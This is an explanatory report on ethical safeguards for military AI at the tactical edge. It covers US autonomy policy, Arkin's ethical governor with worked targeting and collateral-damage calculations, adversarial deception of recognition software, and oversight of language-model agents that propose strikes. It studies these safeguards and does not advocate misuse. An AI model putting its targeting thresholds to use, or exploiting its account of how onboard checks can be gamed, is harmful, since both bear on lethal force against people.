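# Ethical safeguards for military human-AI teams at the tactical edge: coded rules, simulation and human override

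## What human-AI teams at the tactical edge do, and the rules that bind them

Armed forces are putting AI software into the drones, ground vehicles and targeting tools that their smallest units use. The software steers the machine, searches camera images for likely targets and, in some designs, chooses what to hit. People and software that share a task and divide the authority over it in this way are usually called a human-AI team. Ethical safeguards are meant to keep such a team within the law and its commander's intent. They are rules on the use of force written into code, trials in simulation, monitors that run on the machine during a mission, and a person's power to refuse or stop an attack.

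In a hypothetical case, an infantry squad holding a tree line sends up a small drone with a camera, an explosive charge and an onboard computer. Two kilometres out, the recognition software labels a vehicle beside a farmhouse as an armoured personnel carrier. The operator's video freezes every few seconds because the enemy is jamming the radio link, and the vehicle will soon be out of sight behind the building. Headquarters cannot see any of this. The squad is at the tactical edge, the forward area where small units operate with limited power, computing and communications.

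The drone's next step depends on the role its designers and commanders have given the human. With a human in the loop, the drone attacks only if the operator approves that particular attack, so if the link fails before approval, it does not attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks on its own while the operator watches and can stop it. If the link fails, the operator can no longer intervene, and the attack continues unless someone has programmed the drone to break off. With the human out of the loop, the operator has no role after launch.

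One drone can pass through all of these positions in a single flight. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, according to Semafor's short news digest *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The same aircraft may therefore need an operator's approval at the start of a mission but, because of jamming, nobody's by the end. Militaries are hurrying to build such machines partly because drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, by the estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, although that figure does not separate AI-guided drones from those flown by hand.

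### What the law asks of the squad

The squad has the same duties under the law of war with software on the team as without it. Distinction requires it to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so it may strike the personnel carrier but not the farmer's tractor. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, so if a family is sheltering in the farmhouse, the squad may have to let a lone supply truck go. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Sending the drone round for a second look before approving the strike is one such precaution.

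Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. The squad's orders might forbid striking even a lawful target within 500 metres of a clinic without the company commander's permission.

The duty to call off an attack matters a good deal for machines. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding custom. The law permits armies to fire shells that nobody can recall, as they always have, but a shell lands soon after someone decides to fire it. A drone that searches for half an hour may attack a scene nobody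 had looked at when the squad launched it. The longer the search, the more the squad's legal judgement at launch has to cover.

### The 2020 AI principles

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the department's Directive 3000.09, repeats them in full. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to remain answerable for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" requires deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" requires that the relevant people understand how the technology works and can audit its methods, data and documentation. "Reliable" requires each system to have well-defined uses and to be tested for them throughout its life.

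The "Governable" principle applies most directly to override, the human command that stops, changes or replaces a machine's decision. It calls for engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and for people to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The squad's drone therefore needs at least a working off switch. The principle does not specify who holds the switch, how fast it must act, or what should happen if the radio signal carrying the command does not arrive.

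*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO questioned officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects and published the answers on 14 October 2026. It measured the projects against six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which grew out of the earlier principles. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody can switch off a misbehaving system, as the "governable" principle requires. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps. Alissa Czyz, who directed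 the review, also pointed out that the tenets are only a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive does have that force. The department first issued it on 21 November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. According to Lawfare, some leaders had come to read the 2012 text as in effect a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. The revision was meant mainly to make the directive clearer. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that "the core of the directive remains unchanged."

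Its central definition describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was "a human operator". The removal of "human" is probably not a cause for concern, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Alongside that definition, the Department of Defense distinguishes categories of weapon that roughly match the human's position relative to the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but is designed to let an operator step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous. When an autonomous weapon has no such supervision,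 the human is out of the loop.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous as long as a person chose the target, even if software finds, tracks and ranks targets, times the shot and steers the weapon in. If the squad's operator picks out the personnel carrier, the link fails, and the drone flies on and hits that same carrier, the drone has acted as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells it to attack any personnel carrier of that model within a given square kilometre, the flight could look identical to a bystander, but the drone has acted as an autonomous weapon. This is because the directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a type of vehicle.

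The directive's standard for all these weapons is that their design must leave room for the people in charge of them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary has no entry for that phrase. It plainly does not mean that a person must approve each shot, since the same document sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. The judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides what kind of target to look for, where, and for how long. Two further requirements give the standard some substance. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. (The directive also has clauses on operator interfaces. Its glossary counts degraded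 communications among the causes of failure, but no clause sets out what a weapon must do when its link drops.)

There is a reasonable case for leaving "appropriate" open, because a gun that shoots down missiles seconds before they reach a ship cannot wait for approval, while a drone over a village usually can. But the phrase gives engineers no threshold to test against, and it falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. The department also acknowledges that it is managing risk and will not eliminate it. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

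In practice, the officials who apply the word "appropriate" determine much of its meaning. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. At the first review, the officials look at designs and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they want demonstrations, including evidence that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, along with a monitoring regime and a completed legal review.

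Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemptions for autonomous weapons do not cover any that select people as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

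If the squad's drone can strike only targets the operator has picked, it goes through ordinary procurement. If it also has a mode that picks targets when the link fails, it needs both senior approvals, because the requirement covers weapons with both kinds of mode. It needs another review if a later update substantially changes the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets, taking the drone outside what the officials approved.

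The process is demanding on paper, but outsiders have seen little of it in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy and lethality to trigger it, or such weapons had received waivers. When the revised directive came out in 2023, it was still unclear whether any system had ever been reviewed. It is therefore hard to judge from public evidence whether the review would catch a badly designed weapon.

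The directive's scope is also disputed, because it covers weapon systems but not other software. A program that sorts sensor data and hands a commander a list of targets could fall outside it, even if the commander accepts every item. The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, makes the milder argument that people use the existing terms for different things and that an update could tighten them. The CSIS proposal addresses the more serious gap, since a person who approves a machine's list in a few seconds has selected the targets only formally. But it would also bring many ordinary planning tools under weapons review, and the hard part would be deciding which ones to exclude.

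### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, which ran out on 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of it every year after that. The update has to fit a policy that pulls in two directions. Agencies are to clear away "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they are also to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. (The memorandum's contract terms for AI suppliers are a separate matter.)

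"Controllability" in the memorandum means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to "governable" but looser, because corrective action need not mean switching anything off. Under a strict reading, a drone out of radio contact is not controllable until contact resumes, unless an onboard monitor counts as a means of corrective action. A revised directive would have to settle whether it does or leave that decision to the engineers.

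A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six sets of questions about what a fast rewrite might weaken. He was worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians. He was also worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident on an ally's soil, so that the ally would withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. On this view, rigorous testing protects that access as well as civilians. He also asked what safeguards would apply to targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which CSIS wants to bring within the definition.

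Whether the department issued the update is unclear. As of early December 2026, neither an announcement nor the text of a revised directive could be found. The department may still have met its deadline, since it finished its targeting doctrine that spring without publicity. The 2023 wording is the latest that can be described with confidence, and its current legal status is uncertain.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The article does not mention the directive.

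### Targeting doctrine and the British debate

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without disclosing it, and the public knows its contents only through a Bloomberg News report that NDTV carried in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms above, the human would go from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

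The same document also includes new material on limiting civilian harm, warns against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and reminds commanders that they remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and would require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply.

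Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken at face value, the statement goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after review and exempts some defensive ones from that review. The statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing the present, the chapter describes a possible future, and "critical" is open to interpretation. But a statement to a reporter is not binding as a directive is, so the department could drop the commitment without formally changing its policy.

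Britain is having a similar argument, mostly out of public view. Defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's summary of a Financial Times report from about the start of June 2026. One unnamed official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. The report described no decision, and one official's comment is weak evidence of what the government will decide.

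The official's argument still deserves consideration. If jamming makes human approval impossible and the enemy's drones do not need it, a force that insists on approval may lose drones and soldiers that it could have saved. This is a reason to change policy, but it does not change the law, which requires a force to observe distinction and proportionality whatever its enemy does. A government that stops requiring a human to choose each target would have to show that something else in the system meets those duties. The possible substitutes apply at different stages of a weapon's life.

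### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest safeguards come during design, when engineers can leave out the mode that picks targets without an operator, build in a list of places the drone may never strike, or add a software module that checks each proposed attack against coded rules. During testing, evaluators can see how the drone handles farmhouses, tractors, jamming and decoys in simulation and on the range, and can refuse to pass it. The two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 take place at the start of formal development and at the end of testing.

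After that, people in the field make the decisions. At authorisation, a commander decides whether to launch and within what limits of area, time and target type, and an operator with a human-in-the-loop system decides on each strike. During execution, while the drone is searching or closing in, any safeguard has to run on board or over a link that may be failing. It can check that the target still matches the one the operator approved, or take control from the main software when the drone is about to leave its assigned area. Abort, between the decision to attack and the impact, is the last chance to stop a mistaken strike. It works only if the operator notices the mistake in time and the command gets through, or if someone has set the drone beforehand to break off when the link is lost.

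## Coding the laws of war and rules of engagement into the machine

The best-known attempt to write the law of war into a weapon's software is the ethical governor, a module that checks each proposed use of force against coded rules and blocks those that fail. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it with his students in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. He named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. On the squad's drone, the module would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), gave the aim as robots that can "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

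### What the governor checks

Each time the robot's controller proposes an action, such as "fire a missile at this vehicle", the governor builds a new list of true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". It bases the list on the proposed action, the output of the perception software, including how certain that software is about the target, and the details of the mission, such as the boundaries of the area and any intelligence that arrives over the network. It then compares the list with the stored rules.

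Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations only from the rules of engagement. A rule is a short record with a type, an origin, an on/off flag, a description for human readers and a logical condition. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has the condition "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means that the perception software has identified the target with enough certainty. The logic is no more complicated than this, and Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that it "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

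Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the overall requirement as ρ ∉ P(unethical), meaning that no action ρ the robot carries out may belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. If a proposed action is in that set, the governor replaces it with ∅ (doing nothing) or an acceptable alternative.

The test itself fits into four lines. Let λ be the certainty about the target and τ the minimum that the mission demands. Let F be the active prohibitions, O the active obligations, n the military importance of the target, and H(n) the most civilian harm that a target of that importance can justify. The attack goes ahead only if

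- λ ≥ τ, and
- every f in F is false, and
- at least one o in O is true, and
- for some weapon w and release position x, harm(w, x) ≤ H(n).

Before the robot can attack, the software must identify the target with enough certainty, no prohibition may apply, an order must require the attack, and the attack must be possible with tolerable harm. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Operators can override the governor if they explicitly take responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes companion software for assigning that responsibility.

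Gaps in the two sets of rules have opposite effects. If nobody has written an obligation that covers a target, the robot holds its fire. But if nobody has written the prohibition that protects a dam, for example, the other prohibitions will not stop an attack on it.

Once the rules allow an attack, a component called the collateral damage estimator looks for a way to carry it out. In the prototype, it started with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tried every release position from which that weapon would work. It rejected positions that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital, and estimated the casualties and damage for the rest. If even the least harmful position was too harmful for a target of that importance, it repeated the search with a less effective weapon, and the attack did not go ahead if no weapon was acceptable.

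The prototype rated importance from 1 to 5. At 1 it allowed no collateral damage, at 2 a low level, at 3 and 4 a medium level, and at 5 any level, including high. The researchers made up these limits and the weapon data for the demonstration. In that data, a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet, while a chain gun had a 2 per cent chance and could hurt civilians within one foot.

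The search is less protective than it sounds because it finds the least harmful position only for the most effective weapon and stops as soon as the result falls within the limit. If the bomb would probably kill one bystander and the limit permits that, the software does not evaluate a missile that would kill none. To meet the duty to take precautions, a real system would probably have to compare weapons as well as positions.

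### What the simulations showed

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set path with orders to attack enemy troops, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. The researchers had set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported that reason. Many people would want that outcome, but it depended entirely on the location, and that rule would not have applied if the soldiers had been burying their comrade in an unmarked field.

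In another, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack altogether, and the drone had an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The estimator rejected release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments and found one for the 500-pound bomb that spared both. The people in the taxi were still inside the area where the bomb might kill civilians. Because the target's importance allowed for limited harm, the governor let the attack go ahead.

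In both runs the logic worked as its designers intended, but it did not have to establish the facts, which is the hardest part. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey of such systems, point out that the case studies supply the relevant facts as part of the scenario. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that their research assumes a machine can tell targets apart accurately and quantify its own uncertainty, an ability they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reproduced the conclusions of Arkin's longer 2007 report, which called the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

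The group also built the ethical adaptor, a module for strikes that go wrong. After each strike, it compares the harm the robot observes or troops report with the harm the governor predicted. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the module adds to a running total that the researchers call guilt, though they stress that it is only a number. As the total rises, the robot's weapons lock, starting with the most destructive, until it can only do reconnaissance. In one simulated mission, a bomb expected to hurt no civilians killed two and badly damaged a building. This produced a weighted score of 77. Because the mission was of medium importance, the module multiplied the score by 0.75, giving about 58 on a scale where 100 locks every weapon.

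The designers acknowledged that they chose the weights arbitrarily. The scaling factor is more troubling, because it makes the same two deaths count for less on a more important mission. The total also depends on somebody finding the bodies. Nearby troops did this in the simulation, but a drone that strikes two kilometres from its squad may have nobody there to do it.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use this work. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer for *Communications of the ACM*, "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback."

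### One strike through the governor

Suppose the squad's commander has sent the drone to attack armoured personnel carriers in a specified square kilometre, and the radio link has since failed. The drone finds the vehicle beside the farmhouse and selects it as a potential target. The numbers below are invented.

| Check | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that this is an enemy carrier | 0.94, minimum 0.90 | Passes |
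| Prohibition: outside the assigned area | 300 metres inside it | False |
| Prohibition: within 500 metres of a clinic | Nearest clinic 1.2 km away | False |
| Prohibition: crew surrendered or wounded | No sign of either | False |
| Obligation: attack carriers in this area | Order in force | True |
| Harm if the drone strikes from the house side | 0.60 expected casualties, limit 0.50 | Rejected |
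| Harm if the drone strikes from the road side | 0.18 expected casualties, limit 0.50 | Passes |

Four people live in the farmhouse, and the software puts the chance that they are at home at 30 per cent. A strike from the house side would hit each person at home with a probability of 0.5, so the harm figure is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6 expected casualties. From the road side, the vehicle shields the house and lowers that probability to 0.15, so the figure is 0.3 × 4 × 0.15 = 0.18. The commander has rated the target 2 out of 5, which in this example allows up to 0.5 expected casualties, so the governor permits the attack from the road.

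If a thermal camera then shows that the whole family is at home, the 30 per cent becomes 100, the road-side figure rises to 0.6, and the governor blocks the attack. The rules are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the estimate of who is indoors, and it is hard to say how a small drone would get a good one. If dust cut the certainty about the vehicle from 0.94 to 0.86, the governor would also block the attack, and Arkin's design would then let the drone manoeuvre for a better look.

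### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly civilian targets

The 0.94 is as suspect as the 30 per cent. A commander cannot work out from an error rate alone how many of the software's targets will be civilians, because that also depends on how many civilians are in view.

Software that correctly labels 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians can still mark more civilians than combatants as targets. If a drone films 1,000 people in and around a village and 20 of them are combatants, the software would mark 19 of the combatants as targets. It would also mark 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, or 49 people. Civilians would then make up 72 per cent of the 68 people marked.

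In general, if p is the share of combatants among the people in view, s the share of combatants that the software passes, and e the share of civilians that it wrongly passes, then

civilian share of targets = e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + sp].

On a front line where half the people in view are combatants, the same software would approve 475 combatants and 25 civilians as targets, so only 5 per cent of its targets would be civilians. To reach 5 per cent in the village, it would have to mistake only about 1 in 1,000 civilians for combatants, instead of 5 in 100.

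The governor's certainty threshold does not solve this by itself. If engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, it could report 95 per cent certainty that a person is a combatant, which would meet a governor's 90 per cent minimum. In the village, only 19 of the 68 people it flags are combatants, or 28 per cent. Engineers can correct the score for the local mix of people if somebody knows the mix. A second look also helps if its errors are independent of the first. It would leave 18 combatants and two or three civilians flagged. But a second pass with the same camera and software will tend to repeat the first pass's mistakes.

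People are harder to identify than vehicles, since few things on a farm look like an armoured personnel carrier. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and the example gives no reason to think their error rates are lower.

Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the duty of distinction falls on the combatants who direct an attack, so critics are wrong to call autonomous weapons unlawful because they cannot reliably tell targets from civilians. A bomb cannot tell them apart either, and whether it is lawful to drop one depends on the place and the target. On this reasoning, a commander might lawfully use the software on the front line but break the law by using it in the village. That seems right, but it does not excuse the manufacturer, because weapons must also meet basic requirements of predictability and reliability, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous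 Weapons* notes. A reliability figure means little without a description of the place and the people in it.

### Minimally-just AI

If recognising combatants is the weak point, designers could give the software a narrower recognition task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed such a weapon, which they called "minimally-just AI". A person still picks the target, but the weapon carries a few hard-coded rules and breaks off the attack if it detects a protected object or behaviour in the target area that the strike's planners did not expect. This could be a Red Cross symbol, a hospital, school or religious site on a stored list, or a signal of surrender. They hope to prevent incidents involving ordinary weapons, such as a missile hitting a Red Cross building.

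They put Arkin's governor at the other end of the scale and call it the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" machine, which must work out everything that is permitted and sometimes what is required. They think the extra logic creates more room for fatal errors. The two designs have quite different perception requirements.

| What the system has to recognise or know | Ethical governor | Minimally-just AI |
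|---|---|---|
| Enemy combatants and vehicles | Yes, with a measure of certainty | No, a person has picked the target |
| Protected symbols and listed sites | Yes | Yes |
| Surrender | Yes | Yes, including surrender beacons |
| Unmarked civilians near the target | Yes, to estimate the harm | No |
| Military importance of the target | Yes, as a rating | No |

Mistakes do less harm in the narrower system. Suppose that planners have missed a protected object in 5 of every 1,000 strikes. The weapon detects 95 per cent of these objects but raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other strikes. It would prevent about 5 attacks on protected objects and about 20 lawful attacks. Four out of five aborts would be mistaken, again because of the base-rate effect, but here the result is wasted munitions and missed targets. If the weapon fails to detect a protected object, the strike proceeds as it would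 have without the software. The one complication is that an aborted missile has to come down somewhere, so a badly chosen abort point could kill people whom the original strike would have spared.

The protection is also narrow. The weapon would not protect the family in the farmhouse, which has no red cross on its roof, unless they came out waving a white flag. It also would not protect a hospital that planners knew about but wrongly judged to be a military target, because the hospital would not be unexpected. Galliott and Scholz included that condition so that planners could still attack an ammunition store if they knew the enemy had painted a red cross on it.

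An enemy could also deceive the recognition software itself. In one experiment, researchers put marks that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. In response, Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that ran the same images through a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, and recorded no failures. They say the first team had in effect skipped this step by cropping the sign perfectly by hand. They ran no trial of their own and accept that more research is necessary. They suggest publishing the code and images so that everyone can look for weaknesses, which would improve the software but also give an enemy a copy to practise on.

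A weapon that breaks off an attack is in effect refusing an order, and some people seem comfortable with that. In the survey for Arkin's Army project, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already viewed robots positively, so the figures are a poor guide to wider opinion.

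### What a formal proof covers

Even a few simple rules can be coded incorrectly. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, work on formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program has a stated property. One of their examples is ETHAN, a decision-making program that they and their colleagues tried out on unmanned aircraft in unusual situations. A separate planner suggests courses of action and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or one of the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an ethical policy, which specifies which violations are worse than others, and chooses the least bad plan.

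The team used model checking to verify ETHAN. In this method, a tool works through every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach and looks for one in which the property being checked fails. Dennis and Fisher report that ETHAN passed, choosing a plan that violated a principle only when all the other available plans were worse.

This proof is a stronger result than simulated flights can give, since they only sample the possible situations. But it takes the labels, the list of plans and the policy as given. Suppose an aircraft is short of fuel and the planner offers a landing on a road, labelled "may hit a car", or in a field, with no label. ETHAN picks the field. If the camera has missed a walker there, the aircraft hits the walker, yet ETHAN has followed its policy and the proof still holds. The proof would also hold if the planner had overlooked a safe airstrip, or if the policy's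 writers had treated damage to the aircraft as worse than injury to a bystander.

Engineers could similarly prove that the ethical governor never releases a strike while an active prohibition is true. The proof would catch a missing "not" in the code, but it would miss a prohibition that somebody had switched off before launch, and it could not show that the building in the camera image is not a hospital. Dennis and Fisher call the step that turns sensor data into logical statements an under-explored part of the field. In the case studies they surveyed, this step was either very simple or replaced by ready-made facts. They suggest using separate modules to gather evidence about each ethically relevant feature and a single arbiter to apply the rules. Engineers could then test each module on its own task, though this would not improve the evidence.

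Rules about places are the easiest to check, because a vehicle needs only a map and its own position. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin described work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on unmanned undersea vehicles that search an area while keeping out of forbidden regions. The squad's rule about the clinic can be checked the same way if the clinic is on the map.

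### The dispute over proportionality and context

Better sensors would help with distinction but less with proportionality, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Military advantage also depends on what else is happening. Destroying a lone supply truck may bring very little advantage on a quiet day, but a great deal if the truck carries the only fuel for an attack the next morning.

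The governor handles proportionality by rating a target's importance from 1 to 5. People must choose the rating and decide how much harm each rating allows. If they do this before launch, they judge proportionality in advance for a whole class of targets, without knowing who will be at each one. The software then enforces a limit on harm, which is useful and which an ordinary shell cannot do. But this should not be called coded proportionality, because the prototype permitted high collateral damage at a rating of 5, while the law requires an attacker to weigh the harm however important the target is.

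In the UNODA chapter, Arkin draws on earlier work in machine ethics to argue that ethical rules are hard to code because they are usually abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they call for are vague, and they often conflict. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) discusses the contrast between minimal and maximal designs and adds that a maximally-just machine may fall short of the human judgement that the law of war requires.

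Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the governor to argue that software must classify the people in front of it before it can apply any rule. Their legal status depends on what they are doing, since civilians who take part in the fighting become legitimate targets. In many wars the fighters wear no uniform, and even humans struggle to tell them from civilians. A man who carries a heavy crate from a farmhouse to a personnel carrier may be bringing ammunition or potatoes. The governor's code represents that whole judgement with the single term "TargetDiscriminated". Writing more rules does not help much, because each new rule has conditions that the software must also recognise.

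Spiegel also argues that some 50 years of research have produced no clear method for resolving conflicts between norms in AI, other than random or arbitrary choice. The governor avoids part of this problem by always ranking prohibitions above obligations, so an order to attack never outweighs the protection of a hospital. The ranking does not help when holding fire also endangers civilians, for example because the carrier is about to shell a village.

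Arkin's main reply is that robots should be compared with soldiers, who also make these judgements badly. In the UNODA chapter he argues that a robot can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it does not have to protect itself, and that it feels no fear or anger. Its designers can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which he cites as a probable factor when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and do so faster. In an earlier paper, Arkin asked whether it is so difficult to believe that machines already faster and stronger than people could also treat them more humanely in battle. The one decision he leaves to people is the obligation to attack, which has to come from a human commander.

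The argument about self-preservation is the strongest of these because it does not depend on better perception. Designers can already build a drone that waits when it is unsure. Commanders may not let it wait for long, though, since a circling drone drains its battery and may get shot down, and a unit with few drones left has a reason to lower the certainty threshold. The argument about scenario fulfilment is weaker, because a classifier trained mostly on pictures of military vehicles can also force an ambiguous shape into a familiar category. Whether machines would do better than soldiers overall is an empirical question that simulations starting with the correct facts cannot answer. In 2017 Arkin thought that battlefield use of this kind of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away".

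### Rules for language-model agents

A large language model can take the rules of engagement in ordinary English, together with a description of the scene, so nobody has to turn "taking part in the fighting" into a formula. This might help with the problem of context, but the model's behaviour is harder to predict. The same model can give different answers when the wording changes slightly, and no tool can check every possible state of a large neural network the way model checking does for a small program.

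One response is to measure how such models behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) benchmarks legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in their military decisions. A benchmark can help a buyer reject a bad model, but it cannot stop a particular strike.

Engineers could also put something like Arkin's governor around the model. The model would have to submit each proposed strike in a fixed format that names the target, place, time and weapon, and separate code would check the entries against the prohibitions before any command reached the weapon. Limits on area, time and weapon type are easy to enforce this way. The "target discriminated" entry is harder to check, because the check is worthless if the model that proposes the strike also fills in that entry. The information would have to come from another source, such as a separate sensor or the operator.

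## Training or selecting models to match human moral judgement

The ethical governor requires people to decide in advance how much harm each target can justify, and two careful commanders may lawfully give different answers. Some researchers respond by picking a person whose judgement others trust and building a machine that decides as that person would.

The main example is In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. DARPA justified the programme in *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (2022) on the grounds that military decisions often have no single right answer, and that two experienced leaders in the same situation may choose different tactics. This is a problem for ordinary machine learning, which needs a correct answer for every training example. If six of ten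 surgeons would treat casualty A first and four would treat casualty B, a model trained on the majority answer learns to choose A, and the other four surgeons' reasons for choosing B are lost.

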